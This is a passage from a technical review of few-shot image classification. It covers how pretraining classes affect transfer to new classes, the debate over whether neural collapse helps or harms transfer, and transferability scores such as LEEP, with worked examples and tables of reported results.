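Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, worked out mathematically what a classifier with two layers of weights learns about classes outside its training set. Both layers start with random weights, and the first, which produces the features, takes a single step of gradient descent on a squared-error loss. The analysis assumes that the numbers of training images, inputs per image and features are all large and grow in proportion. The training classes can have almost any distribution without heavy tails.

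The network treats every pair of training classes as a separate two-class problem. For each pair, let $\beta$ be the difference between the two class means in the raw input, up to a constant. With one training pair, the features of an image $x$ after the training step are approximately

$$F(x) \approx F_0(x) + k\,(\beta\cdot x)\,a + \text{terms in higher powers of } (\beta\cdot x)\,a,$$

where $F_0$ is the random network's output, $a$ is a vector of random weights and $k$ is a constant. Training therefore affects an image's features only through the single number $\beta\cdot x$. If two images have nothing in common with the difference between the training classes, this number is about zero for both, and the trained part of their features is the same. Any remaining difference comes from $F_0$, which an untrained network would supply just as well.

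For example, take two dog breeds and suppose three numbers describe each image. Malamutes average (3, 2, 0) and Pomeranians average (3, −2, 0), where a positive second number reflects a wolf-like look and a negative one a fox-like look. The table shows three possible training pairs, each with a $\beta$ that has only one nonzero component, for simplicity. The last two columns give the leading term of the average inner product between the trained features of two images, leaving out constants.

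| Training pair | $\beta$ | $\beta\cdot x$, malamute | $\beta\cdot x$, Pomeranian | Two dogs of the same breed | One of each breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and lorry | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Wolf and fox | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Teapot and jug | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on wolves and lorries places both malamutes and Pomeranians on the wolf side. It merges the two breeds, because a malamute's features are as similar to a Pomeranian's as to another malamute's. Training on wolves and foxes separates the breeds by putting them on opposite sides. Training on teapots and jugs contributes nothing. In the first two cases, greater similarity to the training classes makes the features within each breed agree more strongly, but it pushes the breeds apart only when the training classes are wolves and foxes.

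Yoo and colleagues state as a rule that two new classes assigned to the same training class become harder to separate as they become more similar to it. The rule is too strict because they measure separation as the negative inner product between classes, without correcting for the length of the feature vectors. If two classes on the same side move from positions 3 and 5 to positions 6 and 10, the gap between them doubles, but the inner product rises from 15 to 60, so their measured separation falls. In one of the paper's own simulations, two inputs on the same side but at different positions along a training direction still had clearly different features. Two classes merge only when they have the same position along every learned direction. That should happen less often after broad pretraining, since ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs.

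The simulations otherwise agreed with the theory. Greater similarity to the training classes made an image's nearest neighbour more likely to belong to its own class when the two new classes fell on opposite sides, and less likely when both fell on the same side. These trends held with more layers and training steps, although the proofs do not cover those cases.

### Which pretraining classes help

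Yoo and colleagues also trained ResNets on real photographs of cars, birds, products or clothing, and tested each network on new classes from all four sets. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, as the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same class.

| Trained on | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 27.0 | 8.9 | 27.7 | 19.8 |
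| Birds | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| Products | 17.5 | 9.8 | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Clothing | 14.2 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 47.9 |

Training on the same kind of object was best in every column. Across all variants, including networks that started from ImageNet weights, it was best in 29 of 32 comparisons. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, where training on birds gave the worst result on new birds (6.6%) and training on products gave the best (9.8%). This is probably because the bird set has only about a tenth as many training images as the product set, which is too few for a large network.

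In a more direct test of relevance, the researchers added ImageNet classes to the training sets for cars and birds. Adding vehicles to the car set or birds to the bird set improved networks trained from scratch. Adding classes from all of ImageNet had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones, as the theory predicts for pairs like teapot and jug. Accuracy also rose as the researchers increased the share of each dataset's own training classes they used from 25% to 100%, but this also increased the number of images.

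The prediction about merging was tested by removing new classes that matched the same training class as another new class. This raised the score by an average of 2.3 percentage points more than removing the same number of classes at random, and did better in 83% of cases. The result is only weak support for the theory, because new classes that match the same training class probably look alike, and removing lookalikes makes a task easier for any encoder.

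The theory also suggests a weakness in the selection method from *Few and Fewer*, which keeps the 50 pretraining classes that the new images most resemble on average. The average does not show whether different new classes resemble different pretraining classes. Several classes that each resemble one breed should be more useful for telling breeds apart than one class that resembles them all.

Adding more pretraining classes helps little if none of them is relevant to the new classes. Oh and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet with a ResNet-10 trained on mini-ImageNet, which has about a thirtieth of the images. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, the larger network and dataset together raised accuracy by only 2.0 points on satellite images and 1.3 on crop diseases, and lowered it by 0.8 on chest X-rays. Pretraining only on a few thousand unlabelled images from the target dataset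 helped much more. A ResNet-10 pretrained this way with SimCLR scored 92.4% on satellite images, compared with 82.7% after training on mini-ImageNet's labels, and 97.2% on crop diseases, compared with 91.5%. However, the unlabelled images came from the same classes as the test tasks, so only the labels of those classes were new to the network.

### Moving away from ImageNet in steps

Sariyildiz and colleagues took their five sets of 1,000 concepts from successive parts of the WordNet ranking, with level 1 closest to ImageNet-1K and level 5 furthest from it. Each level has about as many images as ImageNet-1K, so scores on different levels are comparable. The researchers trained linear probes on the fixed features of 31 encoders, and every encoder's accuracy fell at every step away from ImageNet.

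The table compares an encoder trained on ImageNet-1K with labels to DINO (trained on the same images without labels) and CLIP. All three are ResNet-50s or close variants. Accuracies are in per cent, and every task has 1,000 classes.

| Encoder | Labelled images per class | ImageNet-1K | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | all | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| DINO | all | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
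| CLIP | all | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 |
| Supervised | 1 | 45.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 |
| DINO | 1 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 15.6 |
| CLIP | 1 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 |

Whether a class was in the pretraining set has the largest effect. With one example per class, the supervised encoder lost 19 points from ImageNet-1K to level 1, while CLIP lost almost nothing.

The decline beyond level 1 is harder to attribute to distance. CLIP did not train specifically on ImageNet's classes, so distance from them should affect it less. Yet with all the labelled images, it lost 3.4 points between levels 1 and 2, compared with 4.8 for the supervised encoder. Much of the decline may therefore occur because the higher levels are harder for any encoder. At one shot, the supervised encoder lost 7.2 points and CLIP 3.3, so distance could explain more of the supervised encoder's decline. CLIP is an imperfect control, because concepts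 far from ImageNet may also be rarer in the web data it trained on.

Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised ResNet-50 separately on every level. The further the level was from ImageNet, the worse the fixed features did relative to the fine-tuned network. This supports a real effect of distance, unless fine-tuning just helps more on harder classes. When they rebuilt the levels using text descriptions instead of WordNet, accuracy again fell with distance, but less steeply. They conclude that WordNet measures likeness better, though the steeper fall could also occur because WordNet groups together concepts that are hard to tell apart.

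Arnold and Sha controlled distance in feature space instead. They trained a network on every class in a dataset, averaged each class's features, and looked for one centre for the training classes and one for the test classes. Each centre defines a distribution over the classes, $p_{\text{train}}$ or $p_{\text{test}}$. The centres minimise

$$J = -\sum_i \log\tfrac12\big(p_{\text{train}}(y_i)+p_{\text{test}}(y_i)\big) + \lambda\,(D-R)^2,$$

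where $D$ is the divergence between the two distributions and $R$ is the divergence the experimenter wants. The first term gathers the classes around the centres, and the second sets how far apart the two groups should be. A small $R$ should give an easy split and a large one a hard split. They then trained new networks on the training classes only and tested them with nearest class means. The table gives their 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent.

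| Dataset | Random split | Easy split | Hard split | Existing split by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 69.2 | 64.0 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| mini-ImageNet | 72.0 | 70.3 | 61.9 | none |
| tieredImageNet | 87.0 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 82.5 |

The choice of split changed accuracy by 5 to 18 points with the same dataset, architecture and number of classes. Splits based on meaning were about as hard as the hardest splits based on features, even though the two kinds of similarity often differ for particular classes.

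The experiment does not isolate the effect of distance from the training classes, because the method for making hard splits also chooses test classes that are close to one another, which could lower accuracy too. Distance also predicted accuracy on individual tasks only moderately well. For an ImageNet encoder, the correlation between divergence and task accuracy was −0.73 on birds and between −0.43 and −0.49 on aircraft, fungi and flowers.

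Fine-tuning the features recovered much of the loss. On the hard splits, five steps raised accuracy from 53.0% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100, from 61.9% to 70.5% on mini-ImageNet, and from 81.9% to 83.6% on tieredImageNet. Arnold and Sha did not report the same test on random splits, so it is unclear how much of this gain depends on distance.

### Unfamiliar classes can be easy

Oh and colleagues measured similarity and difficulty separately. To measure difficulty, they trained a network with labels on 20% of the target dataset and tested it on few-shot tasks from the rest. Its accuracy indicates how hard the classes are when the pretraining data match them perfectly. The table ranks eight datasets on both measures and gives the 5-way 5-shot accuracy of a linear classifier on a ResNet-18 pretrained with ImageNet's labels.

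| Dataset | Similarity to ImageNet (1 = most similar) | Ease (1 = easiest) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 1 | 3 | 79.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 6 | 83.9 |
| Cars | 3 | 5 | 66.4 |
| Plantae (plants) | 4 | 4 | 63.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 5 | 2 | 84.7 |
| CropDisease | 6 | 1 | 92.8 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 7 | 7 | 44.1 |
| ChestX (chest X-rays) | 8 | 8 | 25.5 |

Across these datasets, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.38 with similarity to ImageNet and 0.83 with how easy the dataset is, though eight datasets are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Crop diseases are less like ImageNet than scenes are, but the encoder scored 13.6 points higher on them. Chest X-rays are hard even for a network trained on them, so the encoder's low score there is poor evidence that their distance from ImageNet was the cause.

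Results on birds show how similarity to the pretraining classes can improve accuracy. Birds rank sixth for ease but third for accuracy, presumably because the network had already learned from ImageNet's labels to distinguish many species. A network pretrained by self-supervision on unlabelled bird photographs made more than three times as many errors as the ImageNet encoder, but only 25% more than a supervised network pretrained on mini-ImageNet.

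These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly used small networks, but newer encoders also do well on some unfamiliar domains. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, most of the encoders pretrained only on ImageNet-1K came within 1.5 points of DINOv2-base on satellite images, although DINOv2-base beat all of them by more than 12 points on aircraft.

### A bound based on a reference task

For encoders such as CLIP, outsiders cannot measure similarity to the pretraining data because those data are unpublished. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2024), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, get around this by comparing the target task with a labelled reference task, such as ImageNet, that need not be part of the pretraining data. They transform the reference task in steps until it resembles the target. Suppose the reference classes are bee, wolf and lion, and the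 target classes are dog and cat:

1. Reweight the reference classes, so that bees count for little.
2. Assign reference labels to target labels, for example wolf to dog and lion to cat.
3. Apply an invertible linear map to the features, to bring the wolves near the dogs and the lions near the cats.

The loss $L_T$ of the best linear classifier on the target task then satisfies

$$L_T \;\le\; L_R + H + \tau W.$$

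$L_R$ is the reference classifier's loss after the reweighting. $H$ is the uncertainty in the label assignment, which is 0 if each reference class goes to a single target class and 0.69 if each is split evenly between two. $W$ is the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance between the transformed reference data and the target data, counting differences in both features and labels. $\tau$ is an upper limit on how quickly the classifier's loss can change as the features change. Mehra and colleagues call the right-hand side task-relatedness, and a lower value means the tasks are more closely related.

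Computing the bound requires the encoder, a labelled reference set with at least as many classes as the target, and images from the target task. Target labels help but are not essential, because the transformed reference classifier can provide provisional ones. Across five ResNets, the correlation between the bound and accuracy after fine-tuning was −0.77 for pets, −0.97 for textures and −0.72 for aircraft when the bound was computed with true labels. With provisional labels, the correlation was nearly unchanged for pets and textures but only −0.16 for aircraft. The method therefore works without labels only when the reference classifier already classifies the target images fairly well.

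The bound gives little information about how low the loss will be. With CLIP as the encoder and handwritten digits from MNIST as the reference task, the bounds for two other sets of digits were 2.46 and 2.48. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the bounds do not guarantee a better result than guessing. The actual losses were 2.02 and 2.20, which are also high, probably because the method restricts how sharply the classifier can respond to the features.

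In most of the experiments, Mehra and colleagues also gave the reference task the same number of classes as the target and paired the classes at random. This sets $H$ to zero, and the linear map has to align arbitrary pairs such as wolf and cat. The resulting number measures how easily one set of clusters can be moved onto another, regardless of which classes are similar in meaning.

### When class names are rare words

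A class can differ from an image-text encoder's pretraining data in its images or its name. Luo and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores on fungi and plant diseases to their names. The fungi have Latin names such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, and the plant diseases have unusual combinations of common words, such as "cedar apple rust leaf". If the text encoder has hardly been trained on a name, its vector for that name will match the class's images poorly.

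Using only the image encoder removes class names from the task. The table compares percentage accuracies on these two datasets and on aircraft, whose class names are often codes such as "707-320".

| Encoder | Fungi | Plant Disease | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, names only (zero-shot) | 38.7 | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| CLIP, both encoders fine-tuned | 54.8 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| CLIP, image encoder alone, fine-tuned | 58.9 | 83.7 | 70.7 |
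| Best ImageNet-1K encoder on each dataset, fine-tuned | 62.9 | 86.3 | 57.7 |
| DINOv2-base, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 91.8 | 70.3 |

Dropping the names raised CLIP's accuracy by 4.1 points on fungi and 6.5 on plant diseases, but this closed only a fifth of its gap to DINOv2-base on fungi and less than half of the gap on plant diseases. Even without the names, CLIP's image encoder beat only one of the six ImageNet-1K encoders on both datasets, the dated ResNet-50, despite having trained on about 400 times as many images. Its image features must therefore also be weak for these classes. One plausible reason is that CLIP learned them by matching images to captions, and a caption that says only "mushroom" doesn't help distinguish one species from another.

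Luo and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.88 between how common a dataset's class names are and how much CLIP gains from few-shot training. Their p-value, 0.0039, matches a calculation on eight datasets, although their benchmark has ten. Their main results include clear exceptions to this pattern. Fine-tuning both encoders gained 24.1 points on satellite images, whose classes have ordinary names such as "forest" and "river", but only 16.1 on fungi. Aircraft codes are rare in ordinary text, but CLIP classified 69.2% of aircraft correctly from the names alone, probably because people who post photographs of aircraft often include the code. How often a name appears beside pictures of the class probably matters more than how rare it is in ordinary text.

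## Does tighter clustering in pretraining help or harm new classes?

When a network trains long enough on labelled images, the features of each pretraining class gather around one point and the class means end up about equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Researchers disagree about its effect on new classes. Some argue that an encoder that clusters its pretraining classes tightly will cluster new ones tightly too, so a few labelled images are enough to locate them. Others argue that tight clustering removes differences between images with the same label that may be needed to tell new classes apart.

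### The argument that clustering carries over

Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, make the main theoretical case that clustering helps. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026. The argument has four premises:

1. The pretraining classes and the new classes are independent random draws from one population of classes.
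2. The training images have collapsed, so the average CDNV over pairs of pretraining classes is small.
3. Each pretraining class has many training images.
4. There are many pretraining classes.

If all four hold, a nearest-class-mean classifier with a few labelled images per class will make few errors on new classes, on average.

The proof first generalizes from the training images to all images of the pretraining classes. The training images may cluster more tightly than other images of the same classes because the encoder has adapted to them. This gap shrinks with more training images per class.

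The next step is to generalize from the pretraining classes to new ones, treating each class as a single data point. Average separation over many random pairs of classes is a good guide to the separation of another random pair, just as accuracy on many random images is a good guide to accuracy on another image. Galanti (2026) points out in *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning* that more images per class cannot replace more classes in this step.

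Without constants and logarithms, the limit on the expected error for $k$ new classes with $m$ labelled images each is

$$(k-1)\left[\bar V + \frac{R}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average CDNV on the training images, $N$ is the number of training images per class, and $L$ is the number of pretraining classes. $\Lambda$ is the smallest distance between the means of two pretraining classes, and $R$ is a limit on the length of the feature vectors. The $m^2$ makes the bound worse as labelled images are added, which Galanti and colleagues think is probably an artefact of the proof.

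Unlike earlier bounds, this one can approach zero while $m$ stays at one or five. But with the constants included, it is too large to be useful for a real encoder. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, $\bar V$ is multiplied by about 870, so this term exceeds 100% unless the average CDNV is below about 0.0011. The $1/\sqrt L$ term alone exceeds 100% unless there are more than 800 million pretraining classes, even with the most favourable values for everything else. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose and present them as a proof of concept.

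An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021), argued more directly that a low CDNV itself carries over to new classes, and that low error follows. However, a few pairs of classes with nearly equal means can dominate an average CDNV. If one pair in 1,000 has a CDNV of 10,000 and the others have 0, the average is 10, although the average error is only about 0.05%. A review of the field, *Neural Collapse* (2022), also noted that the resulting error bound could be very large when the transfer error was small. The later proof avoids this problem by carrying over the error rate rather than the CDNV.

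### Training on more classes

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 64 randomly chosen classes, using mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, FC100 and a set of handwritten characters. They then measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the networks' fixed features in 5-way tasks with new classes. With more pretraining classes, the new classes clustered more tightly and few-shot accuracy improved.

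The pretraining classes tended to cluster less tightly as their number rose, because a larger set is harder to separate. Across these networks, tighter clustering of the pretraining classes was associated with worse results on new ones. The experiment supports the premise about the number of classes but does not isolate the effect of collapse. It also does not separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the amount of data, since 60 classes supply twelve times as many images as five.

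The new classes did not strictly collapse either. Their CDNV levelled off above 1, so the average squared distance from an image to its class mean was larger than the squared distance between class means. At that level, the paper's upper bound on few-shot error is far above 100%. The good accuracy must therefore depend on something CDNV does not measure, most likely low scatter along the lines between class means.

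Galanti and colleagues' own results suggest that training can continue past the point that is best for new classes. With 64 pretraining classes, few-shot accuracy peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at about the point where the new classes' CDNV was lowest. Accuracy then fell slightly and the new classes spread out again. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the pretraining data and classes. When they instead chose a network from the first 60 of 100 epochs, using its accuracy on held-out images of the pretraining classes, 5-shot accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher on the three photographic benchmarks.

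### The argument that training on labels removes too much

A classification loss falls when the network separates the labelled classes, but it doesn't require the network to preserve differences between images with the same label. Training may therefore remove those differences or never produce features that capture them, which would make a new task that depends on them hard.

Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) called this problem "supervision collapse" in *CrossTransformers*. They trained an encoder on few-shot tasks drawn from 712 ImageNet classes, using the nearest-class-mean rule. It scored around 50% on tasks with held-out ImageNet classes, where guessing would score about 5%. An equivalent classifier trained on the held-out classes scored about 84%.

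They also searched the training and new classes for the nearest neighbours of images from new classes. Only 5% of the neighbours came from the correct class. Many images had several neighbours from the same wrong training class, such as a screw whose neighbours were buckeyes, which are nuts from a tree. These errors fit the idea that the encoder mainly represents which training class an image resembles. But they do not show that the network once had the missing information and lost it, because a network that never learned to recognise screws could make the same errors.

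To counter the problem, Doersch and colleagues changed half of the training tasks so that every image counted as its own class and the network had to match altered copies of it, as in SimCLR. They tested the encoder with two versions of batch normalization, a step that rescales features using averages from either training or the labelled images of the test task. The table shows how the mixed training changed accuracy, in per cent.

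| New classes | Averages from training | Averages from the test task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 51.6 → 54.5 | 56.5 → 58.0 |
| Handwritten characters | 57.2 → 65.2 | 49.9 → 68.5 |
| Birds | 71.7 → 60.9 | 72.8 → 74.1 |
| Textures | 69.7 → 64.0 | 68.5 → 68.8 |

The aircraft result is the most relevant because ImageNet puts all commercial airliners in a single class, so the labels didn't train the network to distinguish one airliner model from another. Accuracy on aircraft improved in both versions, but only by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The training classes already included 20 kinds of bird, and the bird result depended on the version.

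A change in architecture had a much larger effect. The CrossTransformer keeps a grid of local features and compares matching parts of two images, such as engines with engines, instead of averaging the features into one vector. When trained with labels alone, it scored 79.7% on aircraft, 28 points more than the standard network. A network trained only on labels can therefore still learn details that distinguish aircraft. Much of the problem may come from reducing an image to a single vector.

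In *Spatial Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2020), Ouali, Hudelot and Tami trained a network on mini-ImageNet with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Just 30 directions accounted for 80% of the variance in its 640-dimensional feature vectors. Ouali et al. concluded that cross-entropy preserves only the minimum needed to separate the training classes.

The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. A direction with little variance can still separate two new classes if each class scatters even less along it. Sorscher and colleagues' results with an ImageNet encoder also show that low dimension is compatible with good transfer.

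### Losses that separate the pretraining classes better

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested the effect of clustering more directly. They kept the architecture and the pretraining data the same and changed the loss. For each of nine losses or added penalties, they trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Their measure of class separation is

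$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between two images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. It equals 1 when every class has collapsed to a point. They then trained linear probes on eight other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the losses on ImageNet and three of those datasets.

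| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.46 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

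Across the nine losses, those that separated the pretraining classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Because the losses can differ in more than class separation, Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6% but increased separation from 0.56 to 0.77. Transfer accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7% on cars and from 82.2% to 63.2% on flowers. This temperature comparison is the best evidence here that clustering the pretraining classes more tightly can lower accuracy on new ones.

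The Pets dataset is an exception that supports the explanation. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are ImageNet classes, and it benefited from slightly more separation than standard cross-entropy gives. More separation also helped when the researchers relearned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40 labelled images per class. The features had become specialised for the pretraining classes, which helps when the new task contains the same classes.

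The harm almost disappeared after fine-tuning. On cars, the encoder trained with squared error rose from 15.3% accuracy with a probe to 91.4% with fine-tuning, about the same as the 91.3% for standard cross-entropy. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning also changes a lot. But both the probes and the fine-tuning used full training sets, so these results do not show what happens with five images per class.

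### Splitting a collapsed class

A tight "dog" class can be either harmless or useless when the new task is to separate breeds. Suppose the encoder was pretrained to tell dogs from cats, and their means stay 10 units apart. Two other features describe the dogs. One reflects breed, with malamutes averaging 2 and Pomeranians −2, and a standard deviation of 1 within each breed. The other reflects the background, which is unrelated to breed, and has a standard deviation of 3.

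If the two breeds are equally common and normally distributed, the dog class has a variance of $4+1+9=14$. The table shows the effects of different ways of tightening the dog class in pretraining. The last column is the nearest-class-mean error on the two breeds when their means are known.

| Effect of pretraining on the dogs | Distance between breeds | Standard deviation of breed feature | Variance of dog class | Breed error |
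|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 14 | 2.3% |
| Background scatter shrinks tenfold | 4 | 1 | 5.09 | 2.3% |
| Everything shrinks tenfold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| Breed distance and background shrink tenfold, breed scatter only halves | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 34% |
| Every dog moves to the same point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Shrinking only the background helps, because the classifier then needs fewer labelled images to estimate the breed means. Shrinking everything equally has no effect, because distances and scatter stay in proportion. Shrinking the distance between breeds more than the scatter within them does harm. The dog class is looser in the fourth row than in the third, yet the breed error is fifteen times as high, so the tightness of a pretraining class does not by itself determine whether its subclasses remain separable.

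Kornblith and colleagues' results look more like the fourth row than the third. They tuned each probe's penalty on large weights, so the probe could have compensated if all the features had only shrunk by the same factor.

### Are new classes random draws?

The theorem of Galanti and colleagues does not cover this dog example, because it assumes that the pretraining classes and the new classes come from the same population. If that population included "dog", "malamute" and "Pomeranian", a large random draw of pretraining classes would contain many categories along with their subcategories. The encoder could not then collapse "dog" to a point while keeping "malamute" separate, and Galanti and colleagues note that neural collapse requires classes that do not overlap. If the pretraining classes are broad categories and the new classes are breeds, the two sets come from different populations.

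Galanti acknowledges this limit, writing that there is no reason to expect the theorem to apply when the new classes come from a different source than the pretraining classes. The same-source premise fits mini-ImageNet fairly well, because its classes are a random sample from ImageNet. It fits poorly when someone uses an ImageNet encoder on skin lesions or aircraft models, because the user's needs determine those classes.

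Comparing CIFAR-FS with FC100 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. CIFAR-FS splits the classes of CIFAR-100 at random, while FC100 keeps each broad category on one side of the split. With the same method, Galanti and colleagues scored 81.5% on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC100 at five shots. Distance from the pretraining classes explains only part of this gap, because FC100's 20 new classes come from just four broad categories and are also harder to tell apart.

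Even when the premise holds, the theorem bounds only the average error over random tasks. Suppose a population has 1,000 classes, ten of which are dog breeds that the encoder cannot separate. Two classes drawn at random would both be among these breeds about once in 11,000 draws. Such pairs would barely raise the average error, although the encoder would be useless for telling those breeds apart.

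### Which results conflict

Studies seem to disagree largely because they measure different classes. Galanti and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy improved when the new classes clustered more tightly, roughly as one would expect from the geometry. Kornblith and colleagues measured the pretraining classes instead, and found that transfer worsened when those clustered more tightly. These findings can both be true because tightening the pretraining classes does not necessarily tighten the new ones.

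*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) later found a similar trade-off between the layers of a single VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that were more collapsed had lower probe accuracy on four other datasets (correlation −0.60) but were better for detecting images from unfamiliar classes (0.77). This is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment, because layers also differ in depth and in the kinds of features they contain.

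Harun and colleagues used the result to design a network with two parts. During training, a penalty on the first part, the encoder, pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour, which prevents collapse. The second part, after the encoder, forces the classes to collapse. The network uses the collapsed features to detect unfamiliar images and the encoder's features for transfer, and the researchers report good results on both tasks.

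The evidence on losses in few-shot learning conflicts. Ouali and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes others apart. They report that it clustered each class too tightly, yet it improved accuracy on new classes. With the same image alterations, adding the loss raised one-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 61.8% to 65.0% and five-shot accuracy from 78.6% to 81.6%. A version of the loss that compared local features reached 65.7% and 82.5%.

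The extra tightness may not be what helped. Ouali and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first, with an added term meant to loosen the clusters. One-shot accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.4% with that term and to 66.0% without it. The contrastive loss may have helped by teaching the network more about similarities between images, despite the tighter clusters.

Other few-shot studies also disagree. Kornblith and colleagues cite work by Goldblum and colleagues, who improved accuracy on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS by increasing class separation, and by Liu and colleagues, who improved accuracy with a loss that reduced separation.

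The number of labelled images per class may explain part of the conflict. Low scatter matters most with one or five images per class, when errors in the estimated means are large. Missing information matters with any number of images, and becomes the main limit once there are enough to estimate the means well. Kornblith and colleagues tested only with enough images to do so. Repeating their temperature experiment with one, five and fifty images per class would show whether tighter clustering ever helps enough to make up for the information it removes.

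### What changes without labels

Self-supervised pretraining avoids the cause of supervision collapse. SimCLR treats pictures of two different dogs as different items, which encourages the network to preserve the differences between them. Training the network to match altered copies of a picture can still remove useful information if the alterations change a feature the new task depends on, such as colour when identifying flower species.

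Luthra and colleagues found that much of the scatter within classes remains. A classifier may therefore need more labelled images to locate each class.

The comparison by Sariyildiz and colleagues fits this trade-off. On new concepts close to ImageNet, the ResNet-50 trained with labels beat DINO with one labelled image per concept, but DINO did better with all the labelled images. Clustering is a plausible but unproven explanation for the reversal, because the two training methods differ in more than their use of labels.

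## Scores that rank encoders before fine-tuning

Choosing an encoder for a dataset by fine-tuning every candidate is slow. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning one ResNet-50 on aircraft photographs took about 45 hours, including the search for good training settings, while extracting the photographs' features took 37 seconds. Transferability scores need only the labels and either such features or the network's predictions, so a user can score every encoder and fine-tune only the few that score highest.

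### Four scores and what they assume

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) introduced the log expected empirical prediction in *LEEP*. It uses the network's original final layer, which gives each target image $x$ a probability $\theta(x)_z$ for every pretraining class $z$. From $n$ labelled target images, one estimates how strongly each pretraining class points to each target class $y$:

$$\hat P(y|z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_{i}\theta(x_i)_z}.$$

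The score is the average log-probability that these estimates give to the correct labels:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i|z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big).$$

For example, suppose a network trained on wolves and foxes has to distinguish malamutes from Pomeranians, and there are two labelled images of each.

| Image | Wolf | Fox | Probability of the correct breed |
|---|---|---|---|
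| Malamute | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| Malamute | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| Pomeranian | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 |
| Pomeranian | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The wolf column sums to 2.0, and the malamutes contribute 1.6 of that, so $\hat P(\text{malamute}|\text{wolf})=0.8$. Similarly, $\hat P(\text{malamute}|\text{fox})=0.2$. The score, the average of the four logarithms, is −0.39. A network trained on wolves and lorries might give every dog a wolf probability of 0.9. Each breed would then have a probability of 0.5, and the score would be $\ln 0.5=-0.69$, the same as for guessing.

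LEEP assumes that the pretraining classes carry information about the target classes. It also needs a network with a classification layer, which rules out encoders such as DINO. The variant N-LEEP works without that layer by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the target features and using the mixture's components in place of pretraining classes.

The H-score, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only features:

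$$H = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_f^{-1}\,\Sigma_b\big),$$

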